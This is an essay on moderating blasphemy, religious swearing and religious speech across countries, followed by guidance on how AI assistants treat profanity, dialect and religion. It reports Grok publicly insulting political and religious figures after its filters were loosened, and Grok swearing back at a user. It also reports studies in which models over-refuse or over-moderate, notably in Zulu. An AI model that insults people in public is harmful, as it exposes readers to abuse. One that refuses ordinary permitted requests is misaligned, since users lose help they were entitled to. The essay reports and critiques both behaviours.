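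Believers also disagree about what insults the sacred. Ahmadis follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded their movement in the nineteenth century, and consider themselves Muslims. Pakistan's Penal Code makes it a crime for them to say so, punishable by up to three years in prison. A classifier trained on the majority's ratings in Pakistan could easily learn to flag Ahmadi prayers as blasphemous.

The largest difference between blasphemy and profanity is the danger to the person accused. The Oversight Board's *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy*, a decision from September 2024, lists recent attacks in Pakistan. In one, a crowd gathered around a restaurant because people had mistaken the print on a woman's dress for verses of the Quran. Police got her out, and she later apologised in public. In another, a crowd dragged a tourist out of a police station and beat him to death. A moderation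 system can contribute to mistaken accusations too, because a platform that puts the notice "removed for blasphemy" on a named person's post is publicly accusing that person.

### Seven kinds of post

People call at least seven kinds of post "blasphemy", and most of these kinds need a rule that doesn't mention blasphemy. Examples below without a source are invented, and all the examples assume a public forum with members in many countries.

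Religious swearing is the easiest case to decide. Someone in Montreal writes "Tabarnak, j'ai encore manqué l'autobus" ("I've missed the bus again"). The swear word comes from "tabernacle", but the writer makes no claim about religion and attacks nobody. The post stays up, and readers who filter out strong language don't see it.

Mockery of a doctrine or sacred figure offends more deeply. For example, a cartoon might show a priest who has run out of communion wafers and is consecrating crisps. Some Catholics will find it hateful, but it stays up because it makes no claim about what Catholics are like or what anyone should do to them. Readers can choose to filter out religious satire. The same rule applies to an obscene drawing of Muhammad, along with the forum's usual rules on obscene drawings. If a user keeps posting either image in a parish's or mosque's own group, the group's moderators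 can remove it as harassment.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whom a cartoon depicts. The American free-speech group FIRE describes a case in Turkey where officials seized copies of a magazine over a cartoon character called Muhammad. The magazine insists that he is a fictional Muslim killed by Israeli bombs, and that it chose the name because it is the most common in the world. A model that reacts to the name would flag the cartoon without determining whom it depicts.

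Criticism of a religion needs no label. "The Church's ban on contraception has led to deaths, and bishops who defend it should be ashamed" is an argument about a policy and the officials who defend it. Calling the ban "idiotic" would make the post ruder but wouldn't change the decision. If the writer demanded that schools sack all Catholic teachers, the post would be about believers and would need a different moderation rule.

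A minority belief can look like blasphemy to the people reporting it. Suppose an Ahmadi woman in Lahore writes that she is a Muslim and quotes Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, and forty people report her. The reports show that these people reject her theology, but her post breaks no rule. The platform should leave it up without a label and give her a quick way to restrict who sees it. The number of reports is also a reason to check whether someone is organising a campaign against her. Automated tools can make things worse for people like her. *Content Moderation in Social Media* (Frei and Kaufmann, 2025) cites a European Union report in which algorithms were much more likely to class "I am Muslim" or "I am Jew" as offensive than "I am Christian".

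Whether a post counts as quotation or scholarship depends on what surrounds the words. If a historian posts a paragraph from a medieval Christian tract that calls Muhammad an impostor, with a note on who wrote it and why, the post stays up. A system that reads the image of the page but not the note should send such posts to a human reviewer before it acts. If the same paragraph were posted with a row of laughing emoji instead of the note, it would be mockery, so it would still stay up but could fall under the satire filter.

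Hostility to believers falls under the rules on hate speech and threats. One real Bangladeshi post mocked people guarding Hindu temples and ended with an offer to help break the idols. Mockery of idol worship alone would stay up, but the offer is a threat to temples that people already feel they need to guard, so the post comes down whatever most local raters think of it.

A post that accuses someone of blasphemy is the most urgent case, and it may contain no offensive language. Most toxicity classifiers would give a low score to "The chemistry teacher at the girls' school on our street insulted the Prophet on Tuesday." Where such an accusation can lead to mob violence or a death sentence, the platform should remove the post immediately in every country, whether or not it is true. It should keep a secure copy, which the accused may need as evidence, and tell the poster only that the post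 put a person at risk.

### Sacred words in Quebec, Italy and Spain

The force of a sacred word can vary greatly by region, as with words for the communion wafer. Quebec's "ostie" is a strong curse, while "ostia" is a fairly mild exclamation in parts of northern Italy. Spaniards use "hostia" constantly, but in Mexico it normally just means the wafer.

Quebecers swear with the names of objects used in Catholic worship. They string the words together, as in "ostie de câlice de tabarnak" (host, chalice, tabernacle), and turn them into verbs, so "je m'en câlisse" means "I couldn't care less". Softer versions such as "tabarnouche" are about as mild as "darn". The Church ran much of Quebec's schooling and health care until the 1960s, which helps explain why its vocabulary became the province's strongest swearing. A classifier trained on French from France may miss these words, and a moderator who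 relies on translation may take them for literal references to church objects. The words belong in the profanity rules, with severity ratings from Quebecers.

Italians distinguish ordinary swear words from *bestemmie*, which insult God or the Virgin Mary directly. The best known is "porco Dio" ("pig God"). Saying it in public can bring an administrative fine of 51 to 309 euros. Italy's Constitutional Court narrowed the offence in 1995 to insults to the deity, so the equivalent phrase about the Madonna no longer falls under it. Football players can also be suspended for a *bestemmia*. In December 2020 the league's disciplinary judge suspended the Roma player Bryan Cristante for one match for saying one after he scored an own goal.

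"Madonna!" alone is a common expression of surprise, so a word list containing "Madonna" or "Dio" would flag a lot of harmless Italian. The list needs full phrases, such as "Porco Dio". If someone writes "Porco Dio, ho perso il treno" ("I've missed the train"), they are swearing about the train, and a moderator has no reason to treat the post as an attack on Catholics. It can stay up behind a strong-language warning, which is useful because many Italians who swear freely still avoid *bestemmie* (blasphemous oaths).

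In Spain, "¡Hostia, qué frío!" is a remark about the cold, "es la hostia" can be high praise, and "te voy a dar una hostia" means "I'm going to hit you". Only the last may break a rule, as a threat. "Me cago en Dios" ("I shit on God") is much stronger. People say it when they drop a plate, but it can also be deliberate blasphemy. The actor Willy Toledo wrote it on Facebook in 2017, with a similar remark about the dogma of Mary's virginity, while defending women on trial for a mock religious procession. A Catholic lawyers' group complained, and a Madrid court acquitted him in 2020. On the invented forum, the remark about the plate counts as religious swearing and Toledo's post counts as mockery, and both stay up.

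Ratings of these expressions are worth reporting separately for practising Catholics. In New Zealand, religion made a large difference to views of "Jesus Fucking Christ", and an average for Italy could hide a similar split over "porco Dio".

### How many countries punish blasphemy

Counts of countries with blasphemy laws differ because organisations define these laws differently. The Pew Research Center found them in 79 of 198 countries and territories in 2019, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pew survey on blasphemy laws must be supplemented with ground realities*. Pew's definition covers contempt for God and for people or objects considered sacred. *Violating Rights*, from the US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF), counted 84 countries with criminal blasphemy laws in 2020.

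The campaign group Humanists International counted 89 countries with blasphemy laws in 2024. Its president at the time, Andrew Copson, gave the figure in a preface that the group republished alongside Ardiente's *Preface to the 2025 edition* (2025). Seven of the 89 countries allow a death sentence, 63 have prison terms and 19 have fines or other administrative penalties. Copson also mentions ten countries that repealed their laws over roughly a decade, and the totals don't show that such laws are spreading.

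A blasphemy law may also go unenforced. USCIRF's researchers found 732 blasphemy-related incidents in public sources for 2014 to 2018, which is probably an undercount. The state enforced its law in 674 of them, and 78 of those also involved mobs, violence or threats. Violence can also occur without prosecution. Humanists UK's *Freedom to leave or change religion under growing threat, Pew data shows* (2026) gives Pew's newer figure of 94 countries where people used violence or threats to enforce religious norms in 2023, up from 76 a year earlier. Those norms include much besides blasphemy.

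Pakistan has some of the harshest blasphemy laws. Its Penal Code allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad and life imprisonment for defiling the Quran. The Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Pakistan Blasphemy Report September 2024* (2024) notes that police can make arrests without a warrant under almost all the provisions, and that offences protecting all religions carry lighter sentences than those protecting Islam specifically. People who propose reform can face a blasphemy accusation or a mob. The laws also apply to online speech. In March 2024, a court sentenced a 22-year-old student to death over images he had allegedly sent on WhatsApp.

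Pakistan's Supreme Court has recently upheld one death sentence for blasphemy and overturned others. IANS's *Pakistan* (2026) reports that the court rejected the appeal of Qaiser Ayub, a Christian, but acquitted his younger brother because the evidence was weak. The brother had spent almost 12 years in prison. *Siblings acquitted in blasphemy case after 20 years* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a separate case in which the court set aside siblings' death sentences and noted that findings of mental illness raised doubts about culpability. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post in a day, but it can't undo the time someone spends in prison because of a post.

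Indonesia's new criminal code, which took effect in January 2026, allows up to three years in prison for publicly expressing hatred or hostility towards a religion, and up to five for spreading such material, including online. In 2023, under the older rules, a court in Palembang sentenced Lina Lutfiawati to two years in prison for a TikTok video in which she said "bismillah" ("in the name of God") before eating pork. She had attacked nobody, so the video would stay up under the forum's rules.

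In Austria, anyone who publicly disparages or mocks a venerated person, object or doctrine in a way likely to cause "justified indignation" risks up to six months in prison or a fine. The law protects only churches and religious communities established in the country. Denmark abolished its blasphemy law in 2017, then in December 2023 banned the improper treatment of religious texts in public, after a series of Quran burnings.

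### What human-rights standards allow

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Pakistan, Indonesia and Austria have all joined. In paragraph 48 of General Comment 34 (2011), the Committee said that bans on showing disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the treaty. The only exception is for bans on advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit. Even these bans may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and they may not punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine.

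Frei and Kaufmann explain this by saying that religious freedom belongs to people and doesn't protect a religion as such. Insulting a god doesn't infringe a believer's freedom, but abuse can if it creates so much public hostility that members of a religion can no longer practise safely in public. General comments are influential interpretations that courts don't have to follow, and the treaty places no direct duties on companies. Companies should still respect human rights under UN principles on business, which Meta has committed to follow.

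The UN's Rabat Plan of Action sets out a six-factor test for identifying incitement. The table applies the test to an invented sentence, "Those idols won't break themselves", in two situations.

| Factor | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Context | No recent trouble | A crowd damaged a temple in the town yesterday |
| Speaker | A student | A preacher with a large local following |
| Intent | Replies show an old joke between friends | Earlier posts urged followers to "finish the job" |
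| Content and form | No place or time | The caption to a photograph of a named temple |
| Extent | 12 people have seen it | 9,000 people have shared it |
| Likelihood of harm | Remote | An attack is probable within days |

The student's post is nowhere near incitement, while the preacher's has to be removed. A classifier given only the sentence has to score both posts the same. Intent is an especially demanding factor, because under the Rabat Plan neither negligence nor recklessness is enough, and a moderator may have to consider the people who share a post as well as its author. Frei and Kaufmann conclude that automated systems can't do this balancing without people, though they had in mind tools that match or classify content. A current language model can discuss all six factors, but somebody still has to tell it about recent local events, such as what happened at the temple yesterday.

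The European Court of Human Rights has given governments more freedom to restrict blasphemy. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the applicant had suggested at public seminars that Muhammad was a paedophile because of his marriage to Aisha, whom tradition describes as a child. Austrian courts fined her 480 euros, and the European Court found that this did not violate her freedom of expression. It accepted the Austrian courts' view that she had made value judgements without enough factual basis and could stir up prejudice. It also accepted that Austria had a legitimate interest in keeping religious peace, and reasoned that national authorities were better placed to judge the risk to it.

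The Court does not approve every such conviction. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), it ruled for a pop singer whom Polish courts had fined for saying that the Bible's authors were drunk on wine and smoking herbs. The European and UN standards still differ. According to Frei and Kaufmann, the UN Committee accepts restrictions on speech that offends religious feelings only when the speech amounts to incitement.

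A moderator shouldn't treat *E.S.* as an instruction to remove similar posts. The judgment permits Austria to punish the applicant under Austrian law, but it doesn't require a platform to apply that law to users in Brazil.

Political agreement on the UN approach has also weakened. From 2011, the Human Rights Council regularly passed compromise resolutions that favoured judging incitement case by case. After the Quran burnings in Sweden in 2023, it passed an emergency resolution that, Copson argues, treated all desecration of holy books as religious hatred. In 2024, the Council failed to renew one of the usual compromise resolutions.

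### A Pakistani candidate accused on Instagram

The Oversight Board's Pakistani decision concerned an Instagram video with overlaid text that accused an election candidate of "crossing all limits of *kufr*", or unbelief. The video, posted shortly before the February 2024 election, showed six seconds of a speech in which the candidate said that "the person after God is Nawaz Sharif", a former prime minister.

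Users reported the video 15 times. Human reviewers repeatedly found no violation, and Meta closed the last nine reports automatically because of those earlier decisions. Five days after the video was posted, a system that detects posts likely to go viral flagged it, and Meta's policy specialists removed it. By then it had about 48,000 views and 14,000 shares.

Meta's internal guidance already covered the case. Since 2017, the company had told reviewers to remove posts identifying people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan, whether or not the accusation was true. The public rule, however, prohibited "outing" members of an "outing-risk group", a phrase that made little sense in Urdu. Few people would expect that rule to protect a politician from criticism of a public speech. Meta said the video would have stayed up without the added text.

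The Board upheld the removal after using the Rabat factors to assess the risk. It gave weight to Pakistan's record of killings and to how far the video had spread. The author had few followers, but about 9,000 people had shared the post. Some members thought the rule's stated purpose of preventing offline harm was enough to cover the video. A minority thought Meta had to rely on an exception for cases its written rules don't address, and should record each use of it.

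The decision deprived voters of a criticism of a candidate days before an election. The Board recognised this and warned Meta against removing every post containing "kufr". Some users had shared the same six seconds to argue that the clip misrepresented the speech, and a 60-second version with more of the context had about 100,000 views. A keyword filter could have removed posts defending the candidate along with the accusation.

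The Board asked Meta to state publicly that users must not accuse identifiable people of blasphemy where blasphemy is a crime or the accusation puts them in danger. In *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy* (2024), Meta promised to publish this statement in full and to give reviewers more training. It later downgraded its promise on the statement to partial implementation, and at the end of 2025 it was still drafting a more general explanation of why it protects at-risk groups. The public text of Meta's *Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime* doesn't define "outing-risk group" or mention blasphemy, so someone accused of blasphemy would have trouble finding the rule that protects them.

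### Turkey's orders against Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. In July 2025, after a change loosened its filters, it gave users in Turkey vulgar answers about political and religious figures. The authorities alleged that Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The prosecutors' statement in Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* specifically mentions the Prophet.

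News reports from that week differ on what the court ordered. Bianet, a Turkish news site, first reported a nationwide ban on Grok. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described a narrower order against about 50 posts and reported that the chatbot was still available in Turkey. A later Bianet article, *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*, treats these as two orders. On 9 July, an Ankara court ordered the blocking of 50 posts, and X deleted some and hid others only in Turkey. Later, a court whose name was not yet public ordered a ban on Grok's whole X account, which X had not enforced when the article appeared.

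The complaint concerned a living politician, a dead statesman and a prophet, while the July order against the posts cited national security and public order. A platform that classifies such an order as "blasphemy" may overlook its political censorship. Each of the 50 posts needed its own decision, because an obscenity about the Prophet, a joke about the president and a threat would call for different treatment even if one court listed them together. X's mixed response is consistent with some sorting of this kind, but the reports don't explain how it chose. X could also ask xAI to change how Grok answers. That remedy doesn't exist for a human author, and it raises separate questions about how assistants should joke about religion.

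### Should a platform enforce local religious norms?

One argument for restricting blasphemy is that it injures believers. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued in 2009 that many Muslims relate to Muhammad as an intimate model for their own lives, so an insult to him wounds them in a way that the word "offended" doesn't capture. Platforms already accommodate other sensibilities, such as discomfort with nudity, so leaving religion out isn't neutral. This is a good reason for filters and for designing them courteously, but a weaker one for removal, because a platform would have to decide whose sacred things count. If it removed whatever any religion considers blasphemous, it would have to delete both "Jesus is the Son of God" and "Jesus was not the son of God".

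Another argument for following national blasphemy laws appeals to self-government, since Indonesians elected the parliament that passed their criminal code and did not elect the managers of an American company. But these laws often protect a majority from a minority, and even a law with majority support can deny a minority the freedom to describe its own faith, as Pakistan's treatment of Ahmadis shows. People also use blasphemy accusations to intimidate political opponents. A platform that adopts such a law as its own rule also applies it to people elsewhere who never had a vote on it.

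Supporters of enforcement also point to public safety, since an insulting video can lead to riots in which people die. But a platform that removes whatever provokes threats teaches people that threats work. It can usually act on the dangerous posts instead, such as a call to gather outside a church, the accused man's address, or a clip with an accusation written over it. A temporary limit on the insulting video is defensible if violence is imminent, those measures aren't enough, and the limit has an end date.

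The practical argument for complying is the hardest to dismiss. A government can arrest a company's local staff or block its whole service, which also cuts users off from everything else they used it for. Pakistan blocked YouTube from 2012 to 2016 after an anti-Islamic film appeared on the site. In February 2023 it blocked Wikipedia over allegedly blasphemous content, but the prime minister ordered access restored within days because a blanket ban did too much damage. Refusal is therefore risky but not always ruinous, and the risk is greater for a company with employees in the country.

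On balance, these arguments support a worldwide rule against accusations, incitement and harassment, but not against blasphemy. Platforms can then handle government demands through a separate legal process with narrower remedies. Building local law into a classifier or its policy prompt would be a mistake, because the system would apply the law to posts that no court had examined.

### Measures short of removal

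| Measure | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's filter | Hide religious satire from people who ask for that | Doesn't satisfy those who object to the post's existence |
| Warning label | Let readers decide before they look | Can stigmatise the author if the wording is careless |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Stop the platform from pushing a post at strangers | Cuts the author's audience, often without the author knowing |
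| Country-only block | Comply with an order in one place and keep the post up elsewhere | Silences people where the local debate matters most |

A label should describe the content (e.g. "religious satire") rather than judge it (e.g. "offensive to Muslims"), and no label should appear on a minority's statement of belief. Filters are safer than labels because they work privately for each reader. They need several options, since someone who wants to avoid pictures of Muhammad may not mind hearing "hostia". The platform should keep each reader's choices private and not sell them to advertisers, because they may reveal the reader's religion.

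To block a post in one country, a platform typically hides it from people whose connection or account appears to be there. Meta restricted more than 2,500 posts in Pakistan this way in the second half of 2023 after reports from the telecommunications regulator, some of them for blasphemy. Meta first checks a reported post against its own rules and removes it worldwide if it breaks them. It considers local law only after that check. The figure therefore excludes reported posts that Meta removed under its own rules, and it understates the effect of the regulator's reports.

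Users can easily get around country-only blocks with software that disguises their location, and the blocks can affect travellers who have nothing to do with the dispute. They also do little for the author's safety, because relatives abroad can still see the post and send screenshots home. A country-only block is also the wrong remedy for a dangerous accusation, because if the post about the chemistry teacher stays up in London, someone there can forward it to Lahore.

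Before blocking anything, the platform should ask for a written order that names the law and the exact posts, and check that the issuing body has the power to make it. It should challenge overly broad orders when it can do so safely, and block as few posts as possible. Unless the law forbids it, the platform should also tell the author and anyone who tries to view a blocked post which authority demanded the block. It should decide separately, and by a much stricter standard, whether to comply with a demand for the author's identity, because handing over a name can lead to an arrest.

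Each demand also needs its own record. The public facts about the July order against Grok's posts show what such a record should contain and how much of that information is usually missing.

| Entry | The July 2025 order |
|---|---|
| Who issued it, and when | Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, 9 July |
| What the authorities alleged | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values |
| Legal ground for the block | National security and public order |
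| What it covered | 50 posts from Grok's account |
| What the platform did | Deleted some and hid others in Turkey |
| Which posts got which treatment, and why | Not in the news reports |
| Whether each post broke the platform's own rules | Not in the news reports |
| Appeal and end date | Not in the news reports |

The platform should also record who translated the posts, who made the decision and whether the author received notice. If it publishes the totals by country and legal ground, with a copy of the order where possible, outsiders can see when a blasphemy law is being used to protect a president. The record should leave out authors' names, because a list of people whom a government has accused of blasphemy would be dangerous if it leaked. The platform should store any names it needs for appeals separately, limit access to very few staff and delete the names when the appeals end.

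## How an assistant should swear, refuse and discuss religion

A platform can only delete or hide a post such as Grok's, but an assistant's developer can change what the assistant writes next. Doing that well involves four separate choices.

| Choice | Recommended default | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| How to treat users who swear or write in dialect | Answer them as fully as anyone else | Nobody |
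| Whether to talk the way they do | Match their formality, but wait for an invitation before swearing or writing in dialect | Users, unless the developer rules it out |
| Whether to produce profanity on request | Do so, except to abuse a real person | Developers can forbid it, and users can ask for less |
| How to answer requests that touch the sacred | Explain each faith in its own terms, and apply one rule to jokes and criticism about all of them | Developers can narrow the subject, for example in a parish's app |

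A single profanity switch can't cover all this. A bank may reasonably forbid its assistant to swear, but the assistant should still help a customer who writes "where's my fucking card".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat ordinary swearing as a matter of style that people can adjust. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, ranks instructions by who can override them. In the 2025 editions, avoiding swear words is only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction, which context alone can override. In the Spec's example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't have to ask separately for swearing, because the request implies it. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, so a company that builds a homework helper on the same model can prohibit swearing even when a user asks for a pirate.

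Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows users to ask for crude language and profanity. Businesses that build products on Claude can remove this option for their users. Under the constitution, Claude should also be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

Neither document ranks swear words by country, so a developer in Buenos Aires still has to know how offensive each word is there. Both companies revise their rules, so developers should check the current version before relying on a setting.

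### Understanding people who swear or write in dialect

Someone who writes "my fucking boiler's died again, what do I check first?" needs the same checklist as someone who asks politely. The assistant shouldn't comment on the language or assume the user is angry with it. Developers shouldn't put a profanity filter in front of the assistant, because it would discard the question along with the swear word.

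Dialect can change how a model labels a person's mood. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this with 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE). A Gemini model translated the tweets into standard English and then back into AAE, and six open models labeled the mood of each version as positive, negative or neutral. To limit the effect of bad translations, one analysis kept only posts that got the same label in both AAE versions. Gemma 3 still gave the standard English version a different label for 13% of these posts, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48%.

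Part of Llama's figure is probably noise, since the model often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same post. Gemma was much more consistent, so its 13% is better evidence that dialect itself affects the labels. An assistant with this fault might apologise to a user who is joking, or miss that another is upset.

Swear words sometimes carry information, which is an argument against ignoring them. Someone who writes "I can't fucking do this any more" may be frustrated with a tax return or may be thinking about suicide. The assistant should respond to the second possibility, but the rest of the message and the conversation are much better evidence of it than the swear word, and the same sentence without the swear word deserves the same attention.

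### Talking the way the user talks

The same study tested whether models follow a user's dialect. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. For all six models, the standard continuations had lower perplexity, even after text in AAE.

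This comparison is a little unfair to AAE, because people wrote the AAE tweets while a language model wrote the standard versions, and model-written text may be easier for other models to predict in any dialect. The results were more mixed when the researchers offered the models both continuations and asked which was better. After AAE, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% on a separate sample from the same collection.

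These preferences are most harmful when an assistant edits someone's writing. A user who asks it to fix the spelling in a message to her sister hasn't asked it to remove her dialect. Earlier research cited in the study found that Black users are hurt by such corrections and want to choose when an assistant uses AAE.

An assistant that spontaneously starts writing AAE could easily sound like a bad impression of its user. The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity to make their continuations more like AAE. Three native speakers from the research team then compared adjusted and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE passages without knowing which was which. They flagged 35.2% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated, and 5.1% of the adjusted ones.

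Grok's replies on X in March 2025 showed the problem with copying a user's swearing. A user in India asked Grok to list their ten best mutual followers, got no answer and swore at it in Hindi. Grok replied with a Hindi obscenity, told the user to chill and supplied the list. Other people then provoked it to see what it would say, and India's IT ministry contacted X about the replies.

Many users found this funny, and it might have been harmless in a private chat between friends. But Grok was replying to a stranger in public, where one person's swearing doesn't show what other readers will accept. The user had also sworn out of impatience, not to invite banter.

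By default, therefore, the assistant can write short, casual messages if the user does, but it should wait for an invitation before swearing or writing in dialect. In public replies, it should normally keep its own language clean even when invited to swear.

The main argument against this default is that it leaves standard language as the assistant's normal voice, so speakers of other dialects have to ask for what everyone else gets automatically. This is a real disadvantage, but a saved setting reduces it because users then have to ask only once. Developers can also offer regional voices that local speakers have written and tested, which is safer than having a model generate one from a few messages.

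### Swearing on request

People ask for profanity for ordinary reasons, such as writing a novel, translating a film, drafting an angry letter they may never send or finding out what a stranger just shouted at them. The assistant should help with all of these.

An assistant should decline to write abuse meant to be sent to a real person. A user who wants to call her landlord a "thieving bastard" in a letter is venting about a dispute, so the assistant can write it and mention that a calmer version might get the deposit back sooner. It should refuse to write fifty obscene messages to an ex-boyfriend, because that would be harassment. Slurs need more care than ordinary swear words, but the assistant should still explain, translate and quote them accurately when the task requires it.

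*SweEval* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how 13 open models respond to requests for swearing. Its 109 English prompts cover tasks such as emails, sales pitches and social messages, and each includes an instruction to use a particular swear word. Inserting 25 swear words from each of eight languages made 2,725 prompts per language.

The models used English swear words less often than Hindi, Marathi, Bengali or Gujarati ones. They complied most often when the researchers wrote the Indian words in Latin letters, as many people do online. The prompts varied in tone and formality, but the main results compare languages and models, so they don't show whether friendly requests worked better than hostile ones.

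Patel and colleagues designed the test for businesses and counted every completed request as harmful. One prompt asks for a complaint about a broken kitchen appliance that includes a Hindi obscenity. The sample "safe" answer is a refusal that calls such feedback "not productive or respectful". Under this scoring, a model would get a perfect score even if it refused to help every novelist and translator.

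The results are more useful as a test of consistency. If an assistant refuses a request in English but fulfils the same request in Bengali, its developer hasn't chosen a policy for Bengali. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models don't fully understand the Indian words. If so, a user who asks for something mildly rude in Gujarati could get something extremely offensive. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may understand these words better, but a developer can easily repeat the test with words that local people have rated.

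The usual objection to swearing on request is commercial. A screenshot of a company's assistant swearing can embarrass the company even if the user asked for it, and children may be using the product. These are good reasons to let developers switch profanity off, but weaker reasons to switch it off for everybody, since adults who use a general assistant can already find these words in a dictionary.

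When the assistant declines part of a request, it should briefly say which part and then do the rest. The customer with the broken appliance wants a refund, so if the developer has forbidden swearing, the assistant should write a furious letter without it.

### Answering questions about religion

OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% were about Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts and another 16 million about practices and holidays. An assistant that avoids religion to stay out of trouble would mostly turn away people who want help with homework, writing a sermon or preparing for a fast.

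These shares don't show what users believe, because some may be asking about other people's faiths, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out. The five named religions also leave out about 14% of requests, or nearly 10 million a week. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. The same question applies to safety testing, because developers must identify requests about a faith before they can check how well the assistant answers them.

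By default, the assistant should explain a teaching as its followers understand it and make clear whose teaching it is. If someone asks why Catholics kneel before a wafer, it should answer that the Church teaches that Christ is truly present in it. The assistant doesn't need to add "supposedly" or pretend to share the belief. Anthropic's constitution says that explaining what a teaching means to believers doesn't amount to endorsing it. If the user asks whether the teaching is true, the assistant can set out the arguments on each side. It should still answer factual questions, such as the age of a manuscript, from the evidence.

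A devout Muslim may find phrases like "Muslims believe" cold and want an assistant that speaks as a believer. An app run by a mosque can reasonably do this, because its users know whose view they are getting. A general assistant can do it on request, for instance when drafting a sermon, but it shouldn't guess a user's religion from their name or country and change its answers to match.

Religion and custom also matter when the user doesn't mention them. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CulShield, a test built from 2,021 taboos in 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. Some questions asked directly whether a green hat is a suitable present for a Chinese man. Others hid a taboo inside an ordinary request for help, to test whether the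 model would detect it.

Across all the models and three languages, failure rates on the hidden taboos ranged from 64% to 92%. In 68.2% of the English cases, GPT-4o-mini identified the taboo but ignored or broke it. The models also flagged nonexistent taboos, such as a ban on giving green hats in Saudi Arabia, in 9% to 47% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-alarm rate in English, at 10.8%, but it failed on 87% of the hidden taboos.

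The gap between knowledge and behaviour may be smaller than it looks. The analysis counts GPT-4o-mini as recognising about 95% of the taboos, but it answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly, so the standard for "recognising" seems lenient. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, extracted the taboos from websites, wrote the trap questions and graded the answers, though people checked the work at each stage. Most of the weakness on hidden taboos is probably real, but the exact percentages depend heavily on what GPT-4o classifies as offensive.

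After He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on trap questions, its failure rate fell from 67.5% to 22.0%. Its accuracy on the direct questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%, because it now identified taboos too readily. Adding questions from an international survey of people's values reduced this problem.

Models can also leave religion out when users expect it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes research by a consortium of four American universities. The 1,125 US adults surveyed expected religion to appear in answers about grief, family, ethics and similar subjects 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic. The models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time. All four universities have religious affiliations, and people in France or Japan might well expect religion to come up less often.

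A sensible default is to mention religion if the user has raised it or if it would change the practical advice. Someone planning a funeral for a Jewish colleague's father needs to know that Jewish burials usually take place soon after death. Someone who asks how to get over a break-up may not want to be told to see a priest, but an assistant that lists people to talk to can include a religious leader.

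### Whether location or language changes the answer

Users in two countries may get different answers because of where they are, which language they write in or which models they can use. To test this, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They used 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages, and accessed eight of the models through internet connections in 12 countries.

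The researchers counted a reply as moderated if the model refused ("hard" moderation) or if it dodged the question, gave a partial or false answer, or buried the answer in warnings ("soft" moderation). Religion had the lowest moderation rate of the five categories, at 13.3%, compared with 17.1% for politics, 42.5% for sexuality and 52.8% for hate speech. These rates include more than refusals, since the researchers also counted a reply as soft moderation when it firmly disagreed with an anti-gay statement.

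The paper's summary illustrates "geographic variation" with soft moderation rates of 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu, but this is a difference between languages. A Zulu speaker who moved to Berlin and kept writing in Zulu would still face the higher rate. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little Zulu in training and were being overcautious.

The averages by country are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% compared with a global average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's models weren't available there, so Russia's average included only DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of all the models tested. The mix of available models could therefore explain Russia's high average, even if no model treated Russians differently.

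In a fairer comparison, which used one model and one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies to German political statements when the connection was in India, about 35% in Germany and about 29% in Brazil. This is good evidence that location can matter, although the researchers sent each query only once and used a preview version of the model. Because the statements were political, the results can't show that location changes answers about religion.

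Moderation of replies about religion varied widely between models. DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4% of its replies to statements about religion in China, while GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. When the researchers ran DeepSeek's public version on their own computers, the rate was about 24%, so how a company runs a model can matter as well as the model itself. The collection has 53 statements about religion specific to China but only four for Egypt and three for Saudi Arabia, so it is a poor test of how models handle religious disputes in those two countries.

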